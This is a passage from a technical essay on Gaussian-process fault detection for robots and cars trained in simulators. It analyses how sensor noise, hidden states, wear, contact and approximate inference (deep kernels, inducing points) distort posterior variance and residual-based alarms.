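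The third limitation that Guo and Huang list concerns robots and cars. They ran all their tests in Atari and MuJoCo, while physical systems have noisy sensors, partly observable states, dynamics that change over time, and physical constraints that simulators don't fully capture. They write that whether the posterior variance remains a reliable signal under these conditions "has not been validated", and they call developing methods that keep working across the gap between simulation and physical systems a critical challenge for using PolicyGuard in practice.

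## What do real sensors, hidden states, changing dynamics and physical limits do to the variance?

The GP formulas show much of what these four conditions would do to the posterior variance, although Guo and Huang don't work it out. Sensor noise raises the variance during normal operation. Hidden states, changing dynamics and physical limits mostly leave it unchanged and affect the prediction error instead, sometimes in ways that hide a fault.

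### Four parts of a prediction error

*Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and Barreau, 2026) breaks the prediction error into parts, which helps to locate each effect. The method trains a GP on trajectories from a nominal system, then tests whether a new trajectory came from the same system. The GP predicts how much the state changes in one time step, and the residual is the observed change minus the predicted one.

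Let $x_k$ be the true state at step $k$ and $\hat x_k$ the measured state. The function $F_D$ gives the nominal system's change in state, $\hat F_D$ is the GP's estimate of it, and $F_Q$ belongs to the system under test. The residual is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Definition | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise error | $(\hat x_{k+1}-\hat x_k)-F_Q(x_k)$ | Random disturbances, and sensor noise in the observed change |
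| Dynamics error | $F_Q(x_k)-F_D(x_k)$ | A real difference between the two systems |
| GP error | $F_D(x_k)-\hat F_D(x_k)$ | Limited training data |
| Observation error | $\hat F_D(x_k)-\hat F_D(\hat x_k)$ | Predicting from the measured state instead of the true one |

Only the dynamics error reflects a change in the machine. It shifts the residual's mean, while the other three terms spread the residual around that mean. The posterior variance describes only the GP error.

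Known noise levels determine the covariance of the random terms. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues use this covariance to rescale the residuals of a whole trajectory so that, in nominal operation, they behave like independent standard normal variables. The sum of their squares follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for the trajectory. A p-value threshold of 0.05 should flag 5 per cent of nominal trajectories.

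They tried this on a simulated pendulum, using 10 short trajectories as training data and a constant offset of 0.3 radians in the gravity term as the anomaly. At a threshold of 0.2, the test detected 60 per cent of anomalous trajectories from their first 10 steps, but only about 45 per cent from 20 steps. The normal and anomalous pendulums differ noticeably only around steps 8 to 11, so the later steps add mostly noise to the sum. A rough calculation reproduces most of the drop. If a shift gives 60 per cent detection with the 18 residuals from 10 steps, adding 20 residuals without any signal lowers detection to about 49 per cent.

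The test did better on a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, where it detected 80 per cent of anomalous trajectories at a threshold of 0.05. The GP had more training trajectories there, and its error was much smaller than the noise, so a better sensor would have helped more than additional data, which would have made no difference. For the pendulum, the GP's error and the noise contributed about equally.

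These results are modest for a favourable setting, where the noise levels were known and the sensors measured every state variable. The false-alarm rates also come from the theory, because the test trajectories came from the anomalous systems.

A GP trained in a simulator will also have a nonzero dynamics error on a healthy robot, because the robot is not the system that generated the training data. Suppose this error shifts every residual by half a standard deviation. The false-alarm rate of a three-standard-deviation rule would rise only from about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent per residual. But for a system with two state variables, the chi-squared test at a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 27 per cent of healthy 20-step trajectories and practically all healthy 500-step ones. These flags would correctly indicate that the robot differs from the simulator, but they would be useless for finding faults.

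### Sensor noise moves inputs away from the data

Take a robot arm with five joints, whose position and velocity sensors give the GP ten input channels. The engineer has scaled the channels so that the length-scale is 1 in each. The arm is in a state that the simulator visited exactly, which puts a noise-free training point at the true state. If the real sensors add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each channel, the expected squared distance between the measured state and the training point is $10\times 0.04=0.4$. At that distance, the posterior variance is

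$$1-e^{-0.4}\approx 0.33.$$

For a humanoid with 100 channels and equally good sensors, the expected squared distance is 4 and the posterior variance is 0.98. Most channels have only small errors, but the kernel adds up their squares. An ordinary reading therefore has close to the maximum variance, and an alarm with a threshold set in noise-free simulation would fire on almost every step.

The engineer could add the same noise to the simulated data before training. This raises the variance further because the noise now displaces the training inputs too. The expected squared distance doubles, and the two figures become 0.55 and 0.9997. The threshold also rises, so the false-alarm rate returns to its intended value if the simulated noise resembles the real noise. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of differences between simulators and real robots,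 describes real sensor noise as often non-Gaussian, dependent on the state and correlated over time, but many simulators use Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. Some add none by default. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with multipanda_ros2* (2026) reports that the default simulation left out sensor noise that was noticeable on a real two-armed robot even when the arms touched nothing.

The one-neighbour calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a real data set has many nearby points and every extra point can only lower the variance. Fitted length-scales are also often longer than 1. With a length-scale of 3, the variance falls from 0.33 to 0.04 for ten channels and from 0.98 to 0.36 for 100 channels. With a length-scale of 10, the 100-channel variance falls to 0.04. Many engineers fit a separate length-scale for each channel, so a channel with little influence on the output gets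 a very long length-scale and contributes almost nothing to the distance.

Longer length-scales affect the threshold more than they affect how inputs rank by variance. With a single training point, the variance depends only on distance from that point, so stretching all length-scales equally doesn't change which of two inputs scores higher. A fault that shifts one channel by 1, or five standard deviations of its noise, is easy to notice when monitoring that channel alone. The posterior variance separates such faults from normal readings with an AUROC of 0.99 when there are 10 channels but only 0.87 when there are 100, because random errors in the other 99 channels partly mask the shift. If the faulty channel has a very long length-scale, the fault hardly changes the variance.

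Sensor noise that causes false alarms from the variance can also make the standardised residual miss faults. In the 100-channel example, noise pushes the input so far from the training point that the predicted mean shrinks to about 14 per cent of the training output, and the predictive variance is close to the prior variance. The residual test then accepts almost any output that is plausible under the prior.

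### GPs for noisy inputs

Standard GP regression assumes exact inputs. An error in the input matters most where the function is steep, because a small displacement there changes the output a lot. McHutchon and Rasmussen (2011), in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, turn this observation into a model, the noisy-input GP. It treats the inputs as exact but increases the output noise at each training point. For a single input with noise variance $\sigma_x^2$, the output noise variance becomes

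$$\sigma_y^2+\left(\frac{d\bar f}{dx}\right)^2\sigma_x^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the GP's posterior mean and $\sigma_y^2$ is the ordinary output noise. Training alternates between computing the slopes and adjusting the hyperparameters, so the model can learn $\sigma_x$ from the data.

McHutchon and Rasmussen compared a noisy-input GP with a standard GP on 60 points from a nearly square wave, with input noise of 0.3 and output noise of 0.05. The standard GP estimated the output noise as 0.16 everywhere. The noisy-input GP estimated the output noise as 0.052 and the input noise as 0.305.

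For a monitor, the standard GP's estimate is wrong in both directions. On a flat part of the wave, a fault that adds 0.3 to the output is six true standard deviations away but scores only about 1.9 with the inflated noise, so the three-standard-deviation rule misses it. Where the slope is 1, the actual spread of the output is about 0.30, and the same rule flags roughly 11 per cent of normal measurements. (Both figures ignore the posterior variance, which would lower them a little.)

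When a GP is trained in a clean simulator and then run on real sensors, only the test inputs are noisy. *System Identification through Online Sparse Gaussian Process Regression with Input Noise* (2016) points out that many methods handle noise in either the training inputs or the test inputs, but not both. Noisy test inputs are usually handled by moment matching, which averages the GP's prediction over the possible true inputs. The resulting variance is the average posterior variance over those inputs plus the variance of the predicted mean across them. This widens the interval where the function is steep, which helps an alarm based on residuals because input noise causes larger residuals there. It does little for an alarm based on the posterior variance, because it doesn't identify which of the possible inputs is the true one.

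The noisy-input GP also approximates the function by a straight line around each input. Because of this, it may perform poorly when the input noise is large, according to *Gaussian Process for Noisy Inputs with Ordering Constraints* (2015). Penacho Riveiros and colleagues use the same approximation for their observation error and note that it may fail if the dynamics vary over distances shorter than the sensor noise.

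### Bias is a different problem from noise

All of these methods assume that input errors average out to zero, which is not true of a drifting sensor. In the decomposition above, a constant sensor bias cancels from the observed change in state because it affects the readings before and after the step equally. It remains only in the observation error, as the GP's slope multiplied by the bias. This gives the residual a persistent offset, which is largest where the function is steep.

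Qureshi, Ogri and colleagues (2026), in *Input Bias Correction in Gaussian Process Regression*, separate the two kinds of error for a robot that maps a quantity such as light intensity while its estimate of its own position drifts. The drift affects the GP's training inputs, since the robot attaches each measurement to the wrong place. Given a later estimate $\hat\delta_i$ of the position error, their model of each measurement is

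$$y_i\approx h(\hat x_i)+\nabla\mu(\hat x_i)^\top\hat\delta_i+\nabla\mu(\hat x_i)^\top\epsilon_{x,i}+\epsilon_{y,i}.$$

Here $h$ is the true map, $\hat x_i$ the recorded position, $\nabla\mu$ the slope of the GP's mean, and the two $\epsilon$ terms are input and output noise. The bias shifts the expected measurement, while the input noise only increases the measurement's variance.

In a simulation with 20 measurements of a sine wave and a position bias between 0 and 0.5, an ordinary GP's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 81 per cent of the time. The noisy-input GP improved this to just 83 per cent. A variant that corrected the mean but left the posterior variance unchanged reached 96 per cent. The variance was therefore about the right size, but the intervals were centred on the wrong values, an error that cannot be detected from the variance.

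Qureshi and colleagues also drove a small wheeled robot with a light sensor around a room. A GP trained on motion-capture positions had a mean absolute error of 4.89, and position drift raised this by about a third, to 6.46. Coverage with drift was still 94 per cent, almost exactly the intended figure, but this was partly luck. The GP with accurate positions covered 98 per cent because its intervals were wider than necessary, so the extra error from drift only lowered coverage to near the intended level. An engineer who checked only coverage would have missed the increase in error.

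### Hidden states

Even perfect sensors may not measure everything that affects the outcome. Aljalbout and colleagues describe robots with a partially observable Markov decision process, in which observations reveal only part of the state and the robot has to infer the rest from its history. If a GP uses only the current observation, the same input can correspond to several true states with different outcomes.

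A car might brake at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt and 2 m/s² on snow, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s² on each surface. The GP's input contains the speed and brake pressure but not the road surface. If half the training data come from each surface, the GP predicts about 5 m/s², and hyperparameter fitting treats the difference between surfaces as noise with a standard deviation of about 3. After 100 stops at the same speed and pressure, the posterior variance has dropped from a prior value of, say, 25 to about 0.09, but the predictive variance, which includes the noise, is still about 9.

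Suppose a brake fault on dry asphalt reduces the deceleration to 5 m/s². That is ten standard deviations from normal braking on either surface, but the standardised residual is zero because 5 m/s² is exactly what the model predicts. The three-standard-deviation rule accepts everything from about −4 to 14 m/s², so even a complete brake failure, at 0 m/s², passes with a residual of 1.7. The posterior variance doesn't rise either, because the speed and pressure are close to the training inputs.

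If the simulator had included only dry asphalt, the predictive standard deviation would be about 0.3, and every normal stop on snow would have a residual of around 20. A hidden variable thus causes missed faults if it varied in the training data and false alarms if it didn't.

Domain randomisation is a common technique for making policies robust to differences between machines, in which the simulator varies masses, friction and other parameters at random during training. A GP trained on the same data without those parameters as inputs will treat their effect as noise, so its intervals become wide and the monitor becomes less sensitive to faults.

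One remedy is to model the noise level with a second GP, as in Bindini and colleagues' detector and Goldberg, Williams and Bishop's *Regression with Input-dependent Noise* (1997). In the car example, the interval could then stay narrow while the car coasts, when the surface matters little. During braking it would be as wide as before, and a Gaussian interval around 5 m/s² would still be a poor description of two clusters at 2 and 8.

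Separate models for the hidden conditions work better. In *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks*, D'Souza, Pant and Fischmeister (2025) simulate a vehicle driving over asphalt, wet ground and snow. They fit one GP per terrain to the difference between a simple vehicle model and the actual motion. They then compute the likelihood of each new measurement under each GP and combine the results with a learned terrain map. In the braking example, 5 m/s² would be ten standard deviations from both predictions if each condition had its own model.

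The method identifies terrain, though, and doesn't detect faults. It assumes every terrain the car meets appears in the training data, and it rescales the terrain probabilities to sum to one. It would therefore classify a car with weak brakes as driving on whichever terrain fits best, even if none fits well. To catch the fault, a monitor would need to check the residual under the best-fitting model before rescaling the probabilities.

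Another remedy is to give the GP a window of past measurements, from which it might infer the surface or the load. Scampicchio and colleagues include such models among the standard options for learning dynamics. But ten steps of history from ten sensors make 100 input channels. With a noise of 0.2 per channel, the posterior variance is again 0.98, as in the humanoid example, unless the fitted length-scales are long.

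### Dynamics that change over time

The same state and action can lead to different outcomes when friction, temperature, wear or payload changes. Aljalbout and colleagues add battery voltage, which limits the motors' torque, drops under load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely include these effects. For legged robots, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that the friction and softness of real ground vary with wear, moisture and texture, while most simulators keep them constant.

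All of these enter the decomposition as dynamics error, so at a familiar input the whole effect falls on the residual.

According to *Faster and Better?* (2026), a plate in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation, weighs 11.52 g, while the real plate weighs 150 g. An arm holding the real plate half a metre from a joint needs about 0.68 N m more torque at that joint than the simulator predicts. If a GP predicts the simulated torque with a standard deviation of 0.1 N m, the residual is nearly 7 standard deviations for as long as the arm holds the plate normally.

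As a gearbox wears, the residual's mean may drift slowly away from zero while its spread stays the same. The three-standard-deviation rule then has a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent per step once the drift reaches one standard deviation, 16 per cent at two and 50 per cent at three. Drift can also hide faults. If normal wear has shifted the residual by −2 standard deviations, a fault that adds 4 brings it to +2, which is within the three-standard-deviation limit.

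It isn't always clear which of these alarms are false. A cold gearbox and a damaged one may both need more torque for the same movement. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues present their test as a way to detect any change in dynamics, including changes due to degradation or repairs, so it can also flag a repaired robot that has no fault. The residual measures the change, but someone has to use other information to decide whether it matters.

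Closed-loop control can quickly lead the robot into unfamiliar states, where the variance does rise. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that closed-loop operation amplifies every kind of gap between simulator and reality, since each error affects the states that the policy acts on next. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports an extreme case from simulation. The test added a joint stiffness that was absent from training, then commanded a humanoid to walk at 0.8 m/s. A policy trained with domain randomisation made no progress, while the paper's own method reached 0.36 m/s. A variance alarm would probably react to a humanoid standing still when commanded to walk, but only after the walk had failed.

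### Contact, saturation, delay and backlash

Physical limits are difficult for GPs because the usual kernels describe smooth functions. The squared-exponential kernel is also stationary, meaning the correlation between two outputs depends only on the distance between their inputs, so the function varies about equally quickly everywhere. (Engineers also call dynamics that change over time non-stationary, but that is a different property.) The force on a robot's foot violates both assumptions because it changes little while the foot swings through the air and jumps when the foot touches the ground.

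A small example shows how a GP models such a jump. The input is the foot's position along its path, with contact at 0, and the output is the force, scaled to −1 in the air and +1 on the ground. The GP has two training points, one in the air at −0.5 and one on the ground at 0.5. The prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The table gives the results at 0.1, just after the foot should have landed.

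| Length-scale | Posterior variance | Standardised residual, normal landing | Standardised residual, no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3.7 | −5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

With the longer length-scale, the GP fits a smooth ramp through the jump with low posterior variance, so a normal landing triggers the three-standard-deviation rule. With the shorter one, neither a normal landing nor a failure to make contact triggers the rule, but both would trigger an alarm on the variance. More training data near the jump would narrow the problem region without removing it. Because the kernel is stationary, a short length-scale also applies to the swing through the air, where it needlessly raises the variance between data points.

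In the decomposition, this belongs to the GP error, whose size no longer matches the posterior variance because the kernel is wrong. Differences between simulated and real contact also add dynamics error. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators save computing time by simplifying contacts, for example to single points or springs with dampers. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* notes that small errors in contact stiffness, friction or terrain shape can change both the ground forces and the timing of the gait. If the real foot lands slightly earlier than the simulated one, the residual will spike at the same point in every stride.

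Saturation occurs when a command exceeds what the motor can deliver. Suppose the simulated motor can produce 20 N m but the real one, on a weak battery, can produce only 15. The two motors deliver the same torque for commands up to 15 N m, and above that the error grows to 5 N m. False alarms therefore occur mostly during hard manoeuvres. The posterior variance remains low during these manoeuvres because the simulator's data include plenty of commands near 20 N m.

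Delay makes earlier commands part of the hidden state, because the motor is still carrying out an old command when the GP's input already contains the new one. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) fitted simulators to several legged robots and found a delay of 7.5 ms on two of them, ANYmal and TYTAN. A joint turning at 10 radians per second moves about 4 degrees in that time. The delay has little effect on the residual while the speed and command are constant, but it produces an error whenever the command changes quickly.

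Backlash, the play between gear teeth, has a similar effect. The same motor angle can correspond to two joint angles, depending on which way the motor turned to reach it. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which trains a robot hand in simulation, lists simplified actuators, perception and contact physics among its four main gaps. Because the simulated actuators are simplified, the same command produces different forces and movements on the real hand than in simulation.

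### How large the gap is on real machines

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between simulator and machine, including the difference between their predicted next states, averaged over the states and actions that occur on the machine. The performance gap is the difference in how well a policy performs in each. A robust policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. The residual responds to the reality gap even when the robot performs well, so an engineer can learn little from successful transfer about how a monitor will behave.

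Careful modelling reduces the gap between simulator and robot but doesn't close it. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot whose simulator replaced the parallel linkages in the legs with a simpler chain of joints, which omitted part of the inertia and damping. When the researchers measured the missing inertia and damping on the hardware and added them to the simulator, the difference between simulated and real walking in a circle fell from 17.3 to 9.9 per cent, relative to the commanded motion. In a test of a single leg, the errors in joint position and torque fell by more than 80 per cent. These figures compare whole movements, so they don't translate directly into one-step residuals. Still, a remaining difference of about 10 per cent after such detailed work suggests that a healthy robot will rarely match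 its simulator closely.

Two copies of the same robot may behave differently. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with multipanda_ros2* reports pronounced differences between its left and right arms in position, joint torque and control error when they lifted a box together. In another task, updating the simulator's parameters from real measurements nearly halved the error in external force. *Towards bridging the gap* uses one set of fitted parameters for different ANYmal robots, although it says to expect small gaps from wear and firmware differences. A threshold tuned on one robot might therefore sometimes work on another of the same model, but an engineer would have to check.

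Cars combine these problems. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the gap to include sensors, surroundings, other road users, vehicle dynamics, timing and actuation. It also warns that some simulators give different results when the same run is repeated, which makes the gap harder to measure. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) recommends measuring how performance changes with delay and noise, and reporting the full distribution of delays. It would also be useful to measure how a monitor's false-alarm rate changes with delay and noise.

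### Effects on the two alarms

In the table, "variance" means the posterior variance and "residual" means the standardised residual, both from a GP trained in a simulator. Several of these sources usually act at once, and added variance from sensor noise can mask a residual that another source would have caused.

| Source | Main term in the decomposition | Variance in normal operation | Residual | Likely result |
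|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor noise | Noise and observation error | Rises, steeply with many channels | Too large if the model assumes too little noise, insensitive once the variance nears the prior | False alarms from the variance, either error from the residual |
| Sensor bias or drift | Observation error | Changes little if the bias is small | Persistent offset where the function is steep | False alarms, and missed faults where the offset cancels them |
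| Hidden state that varied in training | Noise error | Stays low | Small, because the interval is wide | Missed faults |
| Hidden state that was fixed in training | Dynamics error | Stays low at familiar inputs | Large whenever the state differs from training | False alarms from the residual, missed faults from the variance |
| Wear, payload, temperature, friction | Dynamics error | Stays low until the robot reaches new states | Offset that may grow over time | False alarms from the residual, some missed faults from both |
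| Contact | GP error, with a kernel that doesn't fit | Low with a long length-scale, high with a short one | Large with a long length-scale, small with a short one | False alarms or missed faults, depending on the length-scale |
| Saturation, delay, backlash | Dynamics error | Stays low | Large during hard or fast movements | Bursts of false alarms from the residual |

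## Do learned features and approximate inference change what the variance means?

The calculations so far mostly assumed a GP that takes the robot's raw inputs, uses a suitable kernel and computes its posterior exactly. Large detectors often instead apply the kernel to features from a neural network, use inducing points in place of the full data, and fit thousands of parameters at once. These choices can make the posterior variance much too small or too large even in simulation.

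### Distance between features

A deep kernel passes both inputs through a neural network $g$ and applies an ordinary kernel to the results:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x')=k\big(g(x),g(x')\big)$$

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) explains the appeal of combining GPs with neural networks. Most popular kernels can only adjust the degree of smoothing, which limits GPs on images and other high-dimensional data. Neural networks learn useful features from such data but tend to be overconfident. The combination was supposed to provide both good features and reliable uncertainty.

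With learned features, the variance formula stays the same, but it measures how far an input's features lie from the training features. Suppose a GP predicts a joint's torque from its speed $s$ and the motor's temperature $t$, both scaled so that the length-scale is 1. In the simulator, temperature varies but doesn't affect torque, so the network that learns the features learns to ignore it. As before, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and there is one training point at $s=t=0$. The table gives the posterior variance for an overheated motor at $s=0$, $t=5$.

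| Features | Distance from the training point | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $t$ | 5 | 1.00 |
| $s+0.1t$ | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| $s$ | 0 | 0.01 |

The last row is an example of feature collapse, in which the network gives an abnormal input the same features as a normal one. The variance is then as low as it is at the training point. More simulated data will not help, because temperature is irrelevant in the simulator.

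The residual may still reveal this fault if heat changes the real torque, because the predictive standard deviation is small there. Feature collapse is therefore mainly a problem for variance-based alarms.

Learning to ignore some input differences can be useful. If the simulator randomises lighting or sensor offsets, a network that ignores them will not produce high variance when the real machine's lighting or offsets differ. But the same training also removes symptoms of faults when they don't affect the quantity that the network predicts, such as the final reward in PolicyGuard.

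### Why training can cause collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues gave feature collapse its name in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021). Ober and colleagues, working at the same time, traced a closely related problem to the marginal likelihood, the usual training objective for GPs. Its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y-\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2I|.$$

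The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises complexity. Ober and colleagues prove that if the prior variance and noise are both learned, the first term equals $-N/2$ at the optimum, where $N$ is the number of training points. They conclude that training improves the objective mainly by reducing the complexity penalty, which favours strong correlations between all training points. A neural network has thousands of parameters it can adjust to strengthen these correlations, while an ordinary kernel has only a few.

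They demonstrated the effect on 200 points from a one-dimensional function, using a network with two hidden layers. The deep kernel gave correlations close to 1 between all inputs, and the fit was jagged and worse than the same network's fit when trained without a GP. Correlations this high severely weaken a variance alarm. With a prior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 between every pair of inputs, 200 training points reduce the posterior variance to about 0.01 everywhere, including places the robot has never visited.

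Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute the explanation. The best prior variance depends on the other kernel parameters and on the data:

$$\hat\sigma_f^2=\tfrac1N\,y^\top(\hat K+\hat\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y$$

Here $\hat K$ and $\hat\sigma_n^2$ are the kernel table and noise variance divided by the prior variance. Substituting this expression into the complexity penalty brings back a term that depends on how well the model fits. Wilson and colleagues add that the original argument would also apply to ordinary kernels and imply length-scales so long that standard GP fits would look almost like straight lines, which doesn't happen.

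Their algebra is correct, so the objective does not always favour more correlation. But the collapse in the 200-point experiment still happened, and a neural network can raise correlations with much less damage to the fit than a single length-scale can. Both groups agree that the training procedure matters. Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches reduced the problem and that a fully Bayesian treatment of the network could avoid it. Wilson and colleagues suggest, among other options, training the network first and then freezing it.

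### Constraints that keep features apart

The desired property is distance awareness, which *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu et al., 2020) defines as uncertainty that grows with an input's distance from the training data. Ordinary classifiers usually lack it because their confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary. A classifier that labels a robot's posture as stable or falling could be almost certain about a posture unlike any in its training data if it lies well inside the "stable" region.

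Their remedy, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the network's last layer with an approximate GP and limits how much each earlier layer can stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues put a similar constraint on deep kernels. The aim is a two-sided condition, called bi-Lipschitz:

$$c_1\,|x-x'|\le|g(x)-g(x')|\le c_2\,|x-x'|$$

The upper limit prevents a tiny disturbance from producing a large change in the features. The lower limit is the one that prevents collapse.

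Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. This directly limits only how much the layer can stretch distances. The limit on how much it can shrink them comes from residual layers, which add a correction $r(x)$ to their input instead of replacing it. If $r$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, with $L < 1$, the whole layer multiplies distances by a factor between $1-L$ and $1+L$.

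This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten layers with $L=0.5$, the factor could be between 0.001 and 58. An anomaly ten length-scales from the data could have a feature distance of 0.01, where the variance is almost the same as at a training point. A trained network may never come close to this worst case, but the constraint does not rule it out.

Compression causes a more basic difficulty. A history of 200 steps from ten sensors contains 2,000 numbers. A recurrent network that summarises it in 128 or 256 numbers, as PolicyGuard's networks do, must give some different histories the same summary, because no continuous map to fewer dimensions can keep all inputs distinct. This may be harmless if normal histories vary in only a few ways, but a fault can easily produce a history that differs in some other way.

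*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) assumes without proof that spectral normalisation satisfies the two-sided condition. It also tries a simple alternative, appending the raw input to the network's features, which keeps any two inputs at least as far apart in feature space as they were originally. However, this reintroduces the sensor noise from every channel.

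*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) acknowledges that its constraint covers only the upper limit, and only in the network's final part. The earlier layers of such a model could still lose the symptoms of a fault.

### How well the constraints have worked

Feature collapse is still a known problem. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) states that deep-kernel GPs "notoriously tend to exhibit" it and that it makes their epistemic uncertainty overconfident.

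The most informative recent test is *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026). They took real inputs from 13 data sets and generated artificial outputs from known families of functions, so they could calculate how uncertain an ideal model should be. Of the 17 methods tested, SNGP and a variational latent GP came closest to the correct uncertainty.

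Their definition of epistemic uncertainty is stricter than a GP's. For squared error, it is

$$v_{\text{ref}}(x)+\big(m_{\text{ref}}(x)-\hat y(x)\big)^2,$$

where $m_{\text{ref}}$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the mean and variance of the correct posterior and $\hat y$ is the model's prediction. Suppose the correct posterior has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01, but an oversmoothed model predicts 0.5. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.26, of which the correct posterior variance makes up only 0.01. Wizgall and colleagues found that most methods tracked the variance better than this total, because they missed the error due to the model's own bias.

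The result supports SNGP when training data are scarce or cover the inputs unevenly. It doesn't extend to a dynamics shift, because the same function generates the training outputs and defines the correct answer.

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls SNGP one of the strongest single-model methods. It reports that SNGP is about as good as an ensemble of separately trained networks, both in calibration and in detecting inputs from outside the training distribution, and takes little more computation to run than a single network. But SNGP does not capture the uncertainty that shows up in an ensemble when its networks fit the training data equally well and disagree elsewhere, and a robot's fault could lie in a region where they disagree.

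*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP was more uncertain about images from other data sets than about images like its training data. This is intended, but data from a healthy real robot also differ from the training data of a simulator-trained model. Neither this test nor the benchmark compares healthy and faulty operation of one machine after transfer, so they don't show that a distance-aware network would be more uncertain about faults than about normal operation in that setting.

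### What inducing points do to the variance

Even with good features, a sparse GP can give the wrong variance, because it stores what it has learned about the function only at the inducing points. *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process surrogate modeling for regression problems in physics* (Ravi, Fediukov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sparse variance formula as PolicyGuard, written slightly differently.

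Both possible errors appear in an extreme example with 100 measurements at $x=1$, one inducing point at $x=0$, and the same kernel and noise as before.

| Input | Measurements there | Exact posterior variance | Sparse posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0$ | 0 | 0.63 | 0.0003 |
| $x=1$ | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.63 |

After 100 measurements at $x=1$, the sparse GP is wrongly more certain about the function at $x=0$ than at $x=1$. It treats each measurement as a scaled measurement of the function at $x=0$, although the two values have a correlation of only 0.61. The variance at the inducing point, $x=0$, therefore falls almost to zero. The value at $x=1$ remains uncertain because the inducing point can explain only part of it.

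Training would normally move the inducing point to $x=1$, since the objective penalises unexplained variance at the training inputs. But if the data need more inducing points than the model has, milder versions of both errors can remain. They are especially likely in rare situations, because these contribute little to the training objective. A walking robot's simulation data may contain thousands of stumble recoveries among millions of ordinary steps. If no inducing point lies near those recoveries, every real recovery will have nearly the maximum variance.

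Variational inference, the usual way to fit a sparse GP, can add another error by underestimating the variance. It approximates the true posterior with a simpler distribution, and its usual objective penalises placing probability where the posterior has almost none much more than it penalises missing part of the posterior. For example, if two quantities each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, an approximation that ignores the correlation gives each a variance of 0.19. Sparse GPs usually keep the correlations between inducing points, which avoids this error, but they can still underestimate variance in other ways.

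The approximation can also affect the prediction. Ravi and colleagues compared two models that predict the output of a high-fidelity simulation using data from both that simulation and a lower-fidelity one. On a nonlinear test function with 18 high-fidelity data points, the mean squared error was about 0.000002 with full GPs and 0.00011 with a sparse deep GP, a difference they attribute to the inducing points. Such errors would enter the residual even if the simulator matched the machine exactly.

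### Counting unfinished computation as uncertainty

An exact GP has to solve a system of equations with as many unknowns as there are training points, which takes about eight times as long whenever the data double. A computation-aware GP stops early and counts the unfinished part of the calculation as additional uncertainty. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2025), in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, write its variance as

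$$\tilde v(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-k_*^\top D\,k_*.$$

The matrix $D$ replaces $(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}$ in the exact formula. In the standard construction, $D$ starts at zero and approaches the exact inverse from below, so the variance is never smaller than the exact GP's.

In the simplest version, the solver processes one training point at a time, and points it hasn't reached don't affect the variance. In the example above, after the solver has processed one of the 100 measurements, the variance is 0.64 at $x=0$ and 0.01 at $x=1$. Both values are a little too high, but they are in the right order.

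The most common version uses the conjugate gradient method, which improves the prediction much faster. Hegde and colleagues explain that the variance calculation ignores how the method's steps depend on the training outputs. The prediction is far more accurate than the variance indicates. This variance would be a poor basis for a residual alarm, because if the predictive standard deviation is twice as large as it should be, a fault of six standard deviations appears as one of only three.

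Their alternative uses Gauss-Seidel iterations, which avoid this dependence. They prove that its posterior is calibrated if the true function is a random draw from the GP's prior. It also works best with few test points, which suits a monitor that scores one step at a time. However, the proof's definition of calibration excludes hyperparameters fitted to the training outputs, which is how most GP users set them. The correction also accounts only for limited computation, so a computation-aware GP trained in a simulator would still be overconfident about a machine that behaves differently.

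### A sparse GP at an unseen hospital

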